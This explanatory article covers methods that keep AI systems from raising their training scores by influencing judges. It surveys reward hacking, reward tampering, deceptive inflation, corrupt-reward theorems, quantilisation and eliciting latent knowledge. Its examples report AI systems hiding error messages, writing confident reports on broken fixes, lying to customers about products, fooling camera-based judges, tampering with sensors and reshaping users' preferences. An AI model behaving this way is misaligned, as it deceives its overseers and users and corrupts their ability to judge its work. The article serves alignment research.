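# Decoupled feedback: training an AI to improve outcomes rather than the judge's opinion of them

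## How a score can rise when the world does not improve

Decoupled feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on someone's judgement of their behaviour. These methods aim to stop a system from earning better judgements by influencing the judge. A judgement can improve because the behaviour got better or merely because the judge came to think it had. An ordinary training algorithm receives only the judgement, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

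### Training on scores

In reinforcement learning, a system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, and below the word refers to the AI system being trained.

In a video game, the points on the screen can serve as the reward, but there is no such counter for a good summary or a tactful refusal, so developers use a judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the approach that became standard, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Three processes run at the same time. The policy produces clips of behaviour one to two seconds long. A person watches two clips and marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to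 predict those choices. It gives the clips total rewards R1 and R2, and the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)). The policy then trains on the reward model's scores.

That substitution makes the method practical. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made these in less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. But the policy's rewards come from an imitation of the person, including any errors in that imitation.

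A newer variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the human judge with a language model that reads and scores each answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a judge model vote on each solution to a mathematics problem eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes earned 0.75. An AI judge is inexpensive and can score many kinds of answer, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that it has its own blind spots, which a policy can learn to exploit. The survey extends this concern to programs that check final answers, since they ignore how the policy reached them.

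In this section, a "judge" can be a person, a reward model or another AI. The true outcome is how good the result is by the standard the designers intend, whether or not the judge can see it. Reward hacking is getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Kenton and colleagues could observe reward hacking because they knew the right answers to their problems and kept them out of the training signal. When they trained a policy alone against a fixed, weaker judge, its reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

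### Two paths from an action to its score

In the intended arrangement, an action changes the outcome, the outcome changes what the judge believes, and that belief sets the score. (For a reward model, "belief" is shorthand for whatever estimate of the outcome its score represents.) But an action can also change the belief directly. A written answer is the obvious example, because the text is both the work and the judge's main evidence about it.

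*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) turned diagrams of this kind into a formal tool. Something can be a means to reward only if it lies on a directed path of arrows from one of the system's actions to its reward. A diagram with no such path therefore rules the incentive out, but a path shows only that the incentive may exist, because the influence along an arrow can be zero. Whether the direct path matters in a given case depends on how strong the influence along it is.

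Suppose a coding assistant has a bug to fix, and the judge gives 1 point for a repair that it believes to work and 0 otherwise. The assistant can put its effort into the repair. The repair then works 70% of the time, and the judge believes that it works 70% of the time. Or the assistant can patch something hastily and put its effort into a confident, well-organised report. The patch works 20% of the time, and the judge believes in it 90% of the time. (The figures are illustrative.)

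The careful repair scores 0.7 on average and the report scores 0.9, so training favours the report. If the policy writes the report in a fraction p of cases, its average score is 0.7 + 0.2p and its true success rate is 0.7 − 0.5p. As training raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.72 to 0.88, which looks like progress to anyone watching only the score, while the share of bugs fixed falls from 65% to 25%. In at least 70% of the cases where the assistant writes a report, the code is broken and the judge accepts the report anyway.

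This doesn't require an intent to deceive. A common kind of update compares each action's score with the current average and makes above-average actions more likely. At p = 0.5, the average is 0.8, the report scores 0.9 and the repair scores 0.7, so the update makes the report more likely. The update doesn't account for what the judge would think after learning the facts. The policy only has to write such a report occasionally by accident for training to reinforce it.

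In this example, training can go right even if the judge stays inaccurate. If the judge overrated everything by 20 points, the repair would score 0.9 and the report 0.4, so training would still pick the repair. It would also pick the repair if the judge believed the report 65% of the time, though the judge would still be badly wrong about the report. A method only has to remove the advantage that the report gets from its effect on the judge.

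The nearest published parallel is an example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024). An assistant runs commands to install drivers, and it can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. When no error appears, the user cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid the error from a failed installation. Because the user dislikes runs with visible errors, the assistant learns through RLHF to hide errors.

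The example illustrates a general result. Let s be what happened, O(s) what the judge saw of it, G the true value of a course of events, and B the judge's belief about what happened. Ordinary RLHF learns to score s as the sum, over every possibility s′, of B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′), so the policy trains on the value of what the judge thinks happened. This goes wrong even though the judge values outcomes correctly and lacks only information, which Lang and colleagues describe as an optimistic assumption about people. They say that a policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if, compared with that policy, the judge overestimates it more on average and its score is at least as high. The report-writing assistant fits that definition.

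The only way to close the gap between the score and the real outcome is for the judge to know the exact policy and reason perfectly about it. A judge who knew that the code works only one time in five when this assistant writes a glowing report would put the chance that it works at 20%, and writing such reports would no longer raise the score. Real judges are rarely in that position, especially during training, when the policy changes with every update.

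### The robot hand

A well-known real case comes from the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object. People judged the attempts from video. The system learned to hover the hand in the camera's line of sight, where it hid part of the object and looked on video like a successful grasp. OpenAI traced the failure to the evaluators' difficulty in judging depth and fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

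The post offers an anecdote and a picture, but no count of how often such policies emerged. It is still good evidence that a policy can mislead judges without intending to, since hardly anyone would think a simulated gripper had planned to deceive them. Hovering in front of the object was presumably easier to find by chance than a firm grip, and it scored just as well. The remedy worked because a person noticed the trick and understood what information the judges were missing, so the same approach can't fix a trick that nobody notices.

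### Channel, beliefs and preferences

The direct path from action to score can run through three different places, and a defence of one may leave the others open. For example, guarding the database of ratings well does not help if the person entering the ratings is mistaken.

A system alters the *channel* when it changes the score without changing the judge's opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The 2021 analysis of reward tampering divides such cases into interference with the program that computes the reward, with the feedback that trains that program, and with the information that reaches the program. In an example of the last, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes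 it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. When the judge is a program, feeding it false inputs is nearly the same as giving it a false belief, so the line between this route and the next is blurred. *REALab* (2020) explains that channel tampering is possible because the system and the machinery that scores it are part of the same causally connected world. Textbook reinforcement learning excludes this possibility by assuming that no action can tamper with the reward.

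A system changes the judge's *beliefs* when it alters what the judge thinks the facts are but leaves the judge's standards unchanged. The installer and the robot hand are both examples. The beliefs may also be about the future. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings collected at the end of the conversation, with a language model playing the customer. At that point, the customer's rating depends on a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, based mostly on what the assistant has just said. Satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true utility fell. One trained assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did.

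A system changes the judge's *preferences* when the judge still sees the facts accurately but rates them by a different standard. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating. Over time, it may lead the user to rate more generously or to have simpler tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with numbers. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first exposure scores −100. That exposure makes him want them, so each later one scores +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the total is positive, and the best policy under Bob's moment-by-moment ratings is to make him want conspiracy theories and keep him wanting them.

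This last route is the hardest to define, and closing it is harder still. The obvious repair, scoring everything by Bob's original preferences, would lock him into those preferences even if he started out as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same numbers fit a story in which the influence looks welcome, which suggests that the mathematics alone cannot settle whether Bob's original or later preferences should count. They compared eight ways of defining the goal and found that each one either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be of much practical use.

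Other proposals would limit the system's influence instead of judging it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts changes in preference as natural and treats large or rapid shifts driven by the system as the danger. It proposes limits on the size of each shift and on the total shift. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) labels some parts of the world, such as users' preferences, "delicate" and trains the system only on effects of its actions that do not pass through those parts. Both proposals still require someone to decide what counts as delicate or how much change is too much.

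*Tampering* is interfering with the channel or the judge in order to raise a score, and it is a special case of reward hacking. *Alignment Tampering*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the fact that in RLHF the model being trained writes the answers that people compare, and each comparison records which answer won but not why. If a model's biased answers also happened to be its best written, votes for the writing could also count as votes for the bias. This case does not fit the scheme neatly, because no one has broken into any system and the judge may have no false belief about either answer.

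The strength of these incentives depends on how easily the system can influence people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that systems trained directly on human feedback will often have an incentive to influence people when doing so is easy, but probably not when their outputs barely affect anyone. The harmless record of weak systems is therefore poor evidence of how persuasive systems will behave.

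### Why the judge must stay open to influence

Cutting the direct path altogether would be a mistake, because much of what it carries is information. Suppose a repair works 70% of the time, but a judge who sees only a changed file puts the chance at 50%. An accurate test log that raises the judge's estimate to 70% has influenced the judge and improved the feedback. Lang and colleagues explicitly do not count it as deception when a system causes true beliefs. A judge that nothing could influence would give every action the same score, so a policy could learn nothing from the scores.

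Even giving the judge honest information can make the outcome worse, though. Suppose that preparing the log takes time away from the repair, so that the repair now works 60% of the time and the judge believes it worked 60% of the time. The score has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, but the true success rate has fallen from 70% to 60%. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where the judge underestimates the system less but the system does worse. Training can therefore go wrong even when the judge believes nothing false. A method has to remove the reward for influence that makes the score a worse guide to the outcome while still letting the judge learn what is true, which is much harder than isolating the judge.

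### The phrase "decoupled feedback"

The term "decoupled feedback" comes from the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues that describes the robot in the shower. They noted that in ordinary reinforcement learning every state of the world is "self-observing", meaning that the system learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If being in the shower breaks the sensor, all the evidence about the shower comes from a broken sensor. Their remedy is a formal model in which a system in one state can receive a report on the reward of another, so that reports from other states can contradict the inflated reading from the shower. Separating the true reward from the observed one in this way made possible a theory of what a system can learn from corrupt rewards. Uesato and colleagues later applied the idea to single actions, giving feedback on an action drawn independently of the one the system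 carries out.

Here the phrase has a wider sense. Decoupling means arranging feedback so that what an action does to the judge or the channel cannot raise that action's own score. Liang and colleagues already speak of decoupling in something like this sense, for ratings that no longer rest on predictions the AI could have coloured. The wider sense takes in methods that only shrink the gain from influence, and it leaves a designer five places to intervene:

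- The question can concern an action that the system did not carry out, so that any tampering by the action it did carry out favours no particular answer.
- The timing can move, either forward, so that the judge rules on a plan before the plan can affect anything, or back, so that the judge sees later consequences before giving a rating.
- Another voice can join in, usually an AI critic that earns its own reward by persuading the judge that the answer is wrong, as in the training game known as debate.
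- Several judges can score the same answer, much as Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models in 2017, in the hope that what fools one will not fool them all.
- The judge can work out an answer of its own first, before the system's answer has had any chance to sway it.

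## Proofs about what can be learned from feedback that may be corrupted

In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues asked when a learner can recover the truth from scores that may be false. If learners could reliably detect and discount falsely high scores on their own, designers would not need to rearrange the feedback. But a learner can't recover the truth without further assumptions, and the assumptions that make this possible fit broken sensors much better than mistaken judges.

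### The corrupt reward problem

In the model, a learner moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which the designers want the learner to collect. The learner receives an observed reward R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), where C_s is the corruption function for state s. In most states, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. The house robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C_s returns 1 there whatever the true reward is.

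Unlike noise, corruption doesn't average out over many readings. The shower gives a reading of 1 every time. The paper's real-world example is a system that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. It circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

Regret measures the learner's failure in a given world. It is the true reward that the best policy for that world would collect, minus the true reward that the learner collects. The learner doesn't know which world it is in, so the theorems concern its worst-case regret, the largest regret over all the worlds it might face.

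### Why every learner fails without assumptions

Everitt and colleagues proved that if the true rewards could follow any pattern and be corrupted in any way, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have. They call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar results about search algorithms.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. For example, a state with a true and observed reward of 0.9 becomes one with a true reward of 0.1 and an observed reward of 0.9. The learner sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

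Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original world. The most a policy could collect in the mirror world is t − m. The learner's regret is therefore M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. These add up to M − m whatever the learner does, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Applying this to the world with the largest gap between M and m gives the theorem.

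A robot that distrusts the shower reading and bakes cakes instead is no better off, because the cake reading might be the corrupt one. The paper calls the theorem unsurprising, since readings that could mean anything carry no information. But the theorem does mean that anyone who proposes a remedy must state what they assume about the corruption.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Everitt and colleagues showed that a learner can fail almost as badly as possible even if it is built to maximize the true reward and uses the readings only as evidence about it. Such a learner has no incentive to seek a reading it believes to be false. It can still fail in a world they deliberately made easy, where it can reach every state and stay there, at least half of the states have a true reward of at least one half, and only two states are corrupt.

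A learner visits ten states with reward readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, then settles on the one that reads 1.0. The same readings fit a world in which that state is really worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 is worth 1. The learner would behave identically there and, compared with staying in the best state, lose 0.9 at every step from then on. A suspicious learner that settled on the state reading 0.9 could lose just as much in a similar world. With n states at risk of corruption, the loss per step can reach 1 − 1/n.

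This is a worst case, and a learner that rightly considers such swaps improbable will do well on average. Still, it is less contrived than it looks. Random corruption would seldom affect the state the learner prefers most, but in the shower and lagoon examples, the corruption itself made the states attractive.

More experience doesn't help either, because the learner gets the same reading every time it returns to the state it prefers, and no other state provides any information about that one.

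### Decoupled reinforcement learning

Decoupled reinforcement learning removes that last feature, the self-observation described in the previous section. In state s, the learner receives a randomly drawn state s′ and a reading R̂_s(s′), the reward of s′ as it appears from s. The reading is blank if s provides no information about the reward of s′. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every reading is blank except the one about the current state.

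A state now counts as corrupt if readings taken from it can be false. Corruption therefore depends on the state the learner is in when it takes a reading, not on the state the reading describes.

The paper's example has two states, s1 and s2, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and the learner knows that at most one state is corrupt. In both states, the decoupled learner reads 0 for s1 and 1 for s2. The ordinary learner reads only the reward of the state it is in, getting 0 in s1 and 1 in s2. Each learner can test the four possible pairs of true rewards by counting how many states would have to be corrupt to produce its readings.

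| True rewards of s1 and s2 | Ordinary learner | Decoupled learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | possible, if s2 is corrupt | ruled out: both would be corrupt |
| 0 and 1 | possible, with no corruption | possible, with no corruption |
| 1 and 0 | ruled out: both would be corrupt | ruled out: both would be corrupt |
| 1 and 1 | possible, if s1 is corrupt | ruled out: both would be corrupt |

In the first row, if both states were really worth 0, the decoupled learner would have received false readings about s2 from both s1 and s2, which would require two corrupt states. The ordinary learner received only one reading about s2, so one corrupt state would be enough to explain all its readings. The decoupled learner is therefore left with one possibility, and the ordinary learner with three.

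The ordinary learner happens to lose nothing here by not knowing which of its three remaining possibilities is true, because s2 is at least as good as s1 in all of them. In the ten-state world, where two states can be corrupt, the same kind of ignorance led to a loss of 0.9 per step.

In general, if at most q states are corrupt, a learner can establish the true reward of a state by observing it from one state that is known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the learner can take a majority vote, since at most q readings can be false and all the true ones agree. With q = 2, five states guarantee at least three true readings, whereas readings from four could split evenly. If every state in the ten-state world provided a reading of every state, including itself, at least eight of the ten readings of the learner's favourite would be true, and the learner would discover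 the swap.

Everitt and colleagues proved that when every state meets the condition, a learner can find all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and the average regret of the learner that treats reward as evidence falls to zero. Their proof uses a learner that explores at random, and their bound on the expected time grows exponentially with the number of steps it takes to cross the world. For 25 states, four actions and a crossing time of five steps, the bound exceeds 300 billion steps. A sensible exploration strategy would presumably need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

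### Demonstrations, stories and careful evaluation

Everitt and colleagues used the condition to compare existing ways of teaching a system what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system observes each state's reward only from that state, so it meets the condition only if the state is safe or no feedback is corrupt.

Learning from demonstrations does somewhat better. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches a person act and infers which rewards would explain their choices. A choice reveals something about the states the person could soon reach but little about distant ones, so a state may have fewer than 2q vantage points.

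The paper gives an example in which this fails. A robot can go to either of two rooms, or wait and let a person's action influence where it goes. Whenever it waits in the second room, it sees the person acting to keep it there. The person may prefer that room, or the robot's perception may fail there while the person tries to get it out and succeeds half the time. Both explanations predict the same movements, and nothing the robot observes in the first room helps it tell which is right. A robot that considers corrupted perception the less likely explanation will stay in the second room permanently, possibly against the person's wishes.

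Stories work better because they can describe almost any situation and a system can hear them almost anywhere. A system might find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness, but the stories it hears elsewhere would outnumber them. Occasional careful evaluation by a person can meet the condition in the other way. If it takes place in a laboratory where the designers have secured the channel, that one safe vantage point covers every situation the person evaluates. The authors recommend combining sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

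These conclusions assume that at most q vantage points are corrupt, which the paper describes as most natural for faulty sensors. A sensor that fails in the shower works again in the kitchen, but a person who is wrong about the value of showers will be wrong in both rooms, and so will stories from a culture that shares the error. If all vantage points can be corrupt in a consistent way, the No Free Lunch theorem applies again.

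The model also assumes that the learner always knows which state it is in and that its actions cannot change the corruption function. A system that wins its user's trust may change the feedback it later gets in every state. So the theorem offers real protection for the feedback channel but little for the judge's beliefs or preferences. Decoupled approval, the later version for single actions, does not need a vote among reports from different states.

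### Quantilisation

When richer feedback is unavailable, a designer can make the learner optimise the observed reward less strongly. Everitt and colleagues did this by adapting quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Their learner visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

In the easy kind of world described above, with n states, at least (1 − δ)n states are on the list. At most q of these are corrupt and might be worth nothing, while the others are worth at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which keeps the average regret per step at or below 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06, whereas learners that simply choose the state they rate highest can have a regret close to 1.

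The method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones. One test used a grid of 25 tiles, including a corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With four good tiles, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01, while a quantilising learner with δ = 0.8 averaged a true reward of 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilising learner's average true reward fell to 0.05. This is a discouraging sign for written answers, because those that only sound right may far outnumber those that are right.

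### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues study false scores that come from a judge who sees only part of what the system did, rather than from a faulty reading as in the corrupt reward problem. Their main theorem describes what has gone wrong whenever training on such a judge's scores leads to a bad policy.

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which the judge's estimate exceeds the run's true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short of it, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's average score therefore equals its true value, plus its average overestimation, minus its average underestimation. Deceptive inflation is a rise in average overestimation together with a higher score, and overjustification is a fall in average underestimation together with a lower true value.

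Now suppose that training finds a policy with the highest possible score, and that this policy has a higher score but a lower true value than the truly optimal policy. Score minus true value is then larger for the trained policy, which can happen only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. So the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

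One of the paper's cases, with simplified figures, shows how hard it can be for a judge to avoid both. An assistant is asked to install a software package, and the installation works 90% of the time. A success with an empty log is worth 10 points. A success with a long log is worth 8, because the user dislikes long logs. A failure is worth 0 and leaves an error message. The assistant can also skip the installation, which is worth 0 but leaves an empty log. When the log is empty, the judge assigns probability p to the package having been installed.

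| What the assistant does | True value | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 9 | 9p |
| Installs with a long log | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 10p |

If p is above 0.72, the assistant scores best by skipping the installation. The judge then gives it credit for work it never did, which is deceptive inflation and, strictly, also overjustification, because the judge no longer underestimates any quiet successes. If the judge is more sceptical and p is below 0.72, the assistant scores best by producing the long log. The judge is then completely accurate, but the user is 1.8 points worse off than with a quiet installation, which is pure overjustification. Quiet installation is best for the user, but it never scores highest at any level of trust above zero, because skipping always produces the empty log and never risks an error message.

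*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying point as an inequality. If a truly worse policy gets the top score, the judge must overrate it by more than it overrates the best policy, and the difference must be at least the true value lost. In the previous section's coding assistant example, the glowing report scored 0.9 with a success rate of 0.2, so the judge overrated it by 0.7. The judge didn't overrate the careful repair at all, so the difference was also 0.7, and choosing the report lost 0.5 in true success.

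The inequality also indicates how large a penalty would have to be to deter deception. Li and colleagues add a monitor that reads the whole record and a verifier that checks any deception the monitor reports. Deception is no longer worthwhile when the expected penalty exceeds the extra overrating it brings, and the result holds even if the verifier makes limited errors. Their proof relies on the record containing evidence of the deception, so the monitor has to see what the original judge missed.

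### Modelling what the judge believes

If designers knew exactly what the judge believed on seeing each log, they could try to correct for those beliefs. They could then treat a high rating for an empty log as evidence of how much the judge values a quiet installation, rather than as approval of skipping the installation.

Lang and colleagues showed that even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs, such a correction can recover the true values only up to what they call the ambiguity. Two sets of values are indistinguishable if their differences average to zero under the judge's beliefs. In the driver installation example, a successful run looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the judge's choices depend only on an average of the two outcomes' values. A set of values that made success with hidden errors enormously desirable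 would fit all the feedback as long as that average stayed the same, and a policy trained on it would hide errors.

In the paper's full version of the logging case, the ambiguity disappears because a run's value is the sum of its rewards, and other comparisons determine those rewards. The authors tested the correction in four settings of these two examples, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Corrected training found it in three settings, but the authors attribute one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also proved that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the model of the judge's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Because no real judge comes with a table of beliefs, the experiments show only that the mathematics works when someone supplies one.

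*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses that problem by describing the judge's beliefs in terms of features of an outcome, such as "the hand is holding the ball", instead of complete histories of the world. In the earlier example, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and the ball, and the judges believed it was holding the ball. Someone who knew this would take their approval as evidence that holding the ball is good, and would learn nothing from it about hovering.

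To learn the value of hovering, they would also need clips in which the judges believed the hand was hovering. More generally, the judge's beliefs across everything the judge might observe must span the combinations of features that can occur, meaning that the beliefs must provide enough independent equations to solve for every value. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* states that nobody can model people's beliefs precisely or even list the features people use, and it proposes using foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to build approximate models of those beliefs.

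A judge also has beliefs about the system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes someone who compares two partial routes and prefers the shorter one, wrongly assuming that the system will travel the rest of it perfectly. If the trained system goes astray on that route, the longer one would have been the better choice. In a study with people, changing participants' beliefs about the system's abilities changed their preferences. A usable model of the judge would have to include these beliefs, which presumably shift as the system improves.

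### Eliciting latent knowledge

Lang and colleagues mention an alternative to modelling the judge, which is to let the judge ask the system what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a problem with training a system to answer such questions honestly.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but the forecast looks just as good for others that swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor could hardly forecast the picture from a tampered camera without somehow representing the tampering, so the system already contains the knowledge that the judge needs.

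To extract this information, the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and they hope it will still answer honestly in cases people can't follow.

This training could produce two very different reporters. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports that. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the forecast video would believe. If the camera has been tampered with so that it still shows a missing diamond, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

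Accurate labels can't give the honest translator a lower training loss than the simulator. Suppose people labelled all 1,000 training questions correctly. Both reporters would then give 1,000 correct answers and have the same training loss. If people got ten labels wrong, the simulator would still match all 1,000, because it copies their mistakes, while the translator would match only 990.

This is a harder version of the difficulty with vantage points. Asking more people in more places helps if their errors are independent, but not if the truth depends on something none of them can see or understand, because the simulator will predict all their answers correctly.

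### Replies to the argument

Christiano and colleagues considered two kinds of remedy: collecting data on which the two reporters would disagree, and favouring the translator for reasons other than its answers. They tested each idea by looking for any conceivable predictor for which it would fail.

To get better data, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the results. The operator knows which trick was used, so a reporter that imitates the observers would get some labels wrong. However, a reporter that made the best possible use of human concepts would spot any trick a human operator could devise but miss one that relied on physics unknown to people. AI assistants might teach people that physics. The authors reply that training a network can produce predictive knowledge with fewer resources than any process that produces human understanding, so people's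 understanding could lag behind the network's knowledge at any realistic budget.

Developers could instead penalise complicated reporters, but this would favour the human simulator once the dictionary became more complicated than it. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, which seems more complicated than a dictionary at first, but the dictionary grows as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while the simulator stays the same size. Penalising slow reporters faces a similar objection, but the authors were less sure of it because they couldn't rule out a set of training questions on which simulating a person would always take longer than translating.

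The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. A common proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. But the reporter could pass information in code, through its answers to questions that people can't check. Another common proposal was to require that answers change only slightly when the world changes slightly, since a simulator's answer flips abruptly at the point where tampering becomes invisible. But if the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, a small change to its state, such as inserting the word "not", can represent a large change in the world. A proposal could win a prize by surviving the counterexamples that ARC had already listed, so the awards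 don't mean that anyone solved the problem.

These counterexamples show only that a method can fail. ARC rejects a method if it fails for any imaginable predictor, because it wants methods that will still work on systems far more capable than people. The counterexamples don't show how often training produces a human simulator in actual networks, which matters to someone who only needs a method that works on those networks. The 2021 report acknowledges that direct translation may be the most natural thing for a network to learn.

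Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in its circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent will say what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the result is weaker. Training *may* then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, provided that the training method does not favor one agent over another when both do equally well on the training cases.

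The result depends heavily on that proviso, since a method that chooses arbitrarily among equally successful agents can obviously choose a bad one. The theorem is still useful because it shows that behaviour in training can't guarantee honesty. Something else must favour it, such as the system's internal workings or a known tendency of the training process. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, so their result doesn't address a predictor that has no concept of a diamond.

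Two recent proposals aim to get honest answers in practice. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how strong the oversight behind each judgement is, then prompting it in deployment for the verdict an ideal evaluator would give. This gives the model an incentive to distinguish what a weak judge would accept from what a stronger one would. But no ideal evaluator labelled any of the training examples, so the deployment step relies on a kind of extrapolation that the theorems do not settle.

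*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about itself and rewards answers that match the assistant's actual behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trained model scored 0.907 on records of the original assistant's behaviour, against 0.828 for an outside monitor that read the same records and 0.776 for asking the assistant. The labels come from what the assistant did, so a model can't earn the reward merely by predicting what a person would believe. But the method needs behaviour that someone can check, and in the vault example nobody can check whether the diamond is real.

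## Proofs about asking for feedback on actions the system did not take

A designer who cannot make the judge immune to influence can still choose which action each score reinforces. If an action inflates a score that is used to reinforce a different action, the inflated score does not reinforce the action that caused it. Decoupled approval, the 2020 method of Uesato and colleagues, is a training algorithm based on this idea, with a proof. Its three precursors each remove a different link between what a system does and how it scores.

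### Rating proposals instead of results

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each available action after thinking it over, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an assistant could flatter its user into giving top marks for a week. An ordinary reinforcement learner would learn to flatter because of the high marks that follow. An approval-directed agent would consider only how the user would rate flattery as a proposed action, and most users would presumably rate it poorly.

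This produces sensible behaviour only if the rating covers an action's long-term consequences. The agent can then ignore the future and pick the best-rated action at each step, which Uesato and colleagues call myopic optimisation. The later method MONA is named after the same two ideas, myopic optimisation and non-myopic approval. However, the agent will pass over a good action if the person cannot see why it is good.

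*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares proposals of this kind by drawing a diagram of each. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it optimises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what the system knows when it decides. "Act-based" agents, the wider family that includes approval-directed ones, have the same diagram as an image classifier. The system's answer and the correct label both affect the score, but no arrow runs from the answer to the label, because a guess about a photograph doesn't change what is in it.

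Omitting that arrow is an assumption about the training set-up. If the judge rates an action only after the system has carried it out, the action may have changed the rating, in which case the diagram should include the arrow.

### Training only on answers nobody reads

A prediction is scored against what later happens, but people may act on it first, so the prediction can affect its own score by changing the outcome. The 2019 paper gives the example of a system that predicts that a company's stock will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the system gets full marks.

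*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to keep an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, from earning reward by influencing the people who read its answers. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer.

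Let F be the quantity to be estimated, o the system's answer, and I equal to 1 if the answer is erased before anyone sees it and 0 if not. The reward is I × S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule, such as the negative squared error −(F − o)², which gives the highest average score when o is the true average of F. The reward is zero unless the answer is erased, so the best answer is the average of F in cases where nobody sees o. In those cases o can't affect F, so the system can't increase its reward through manipulation.

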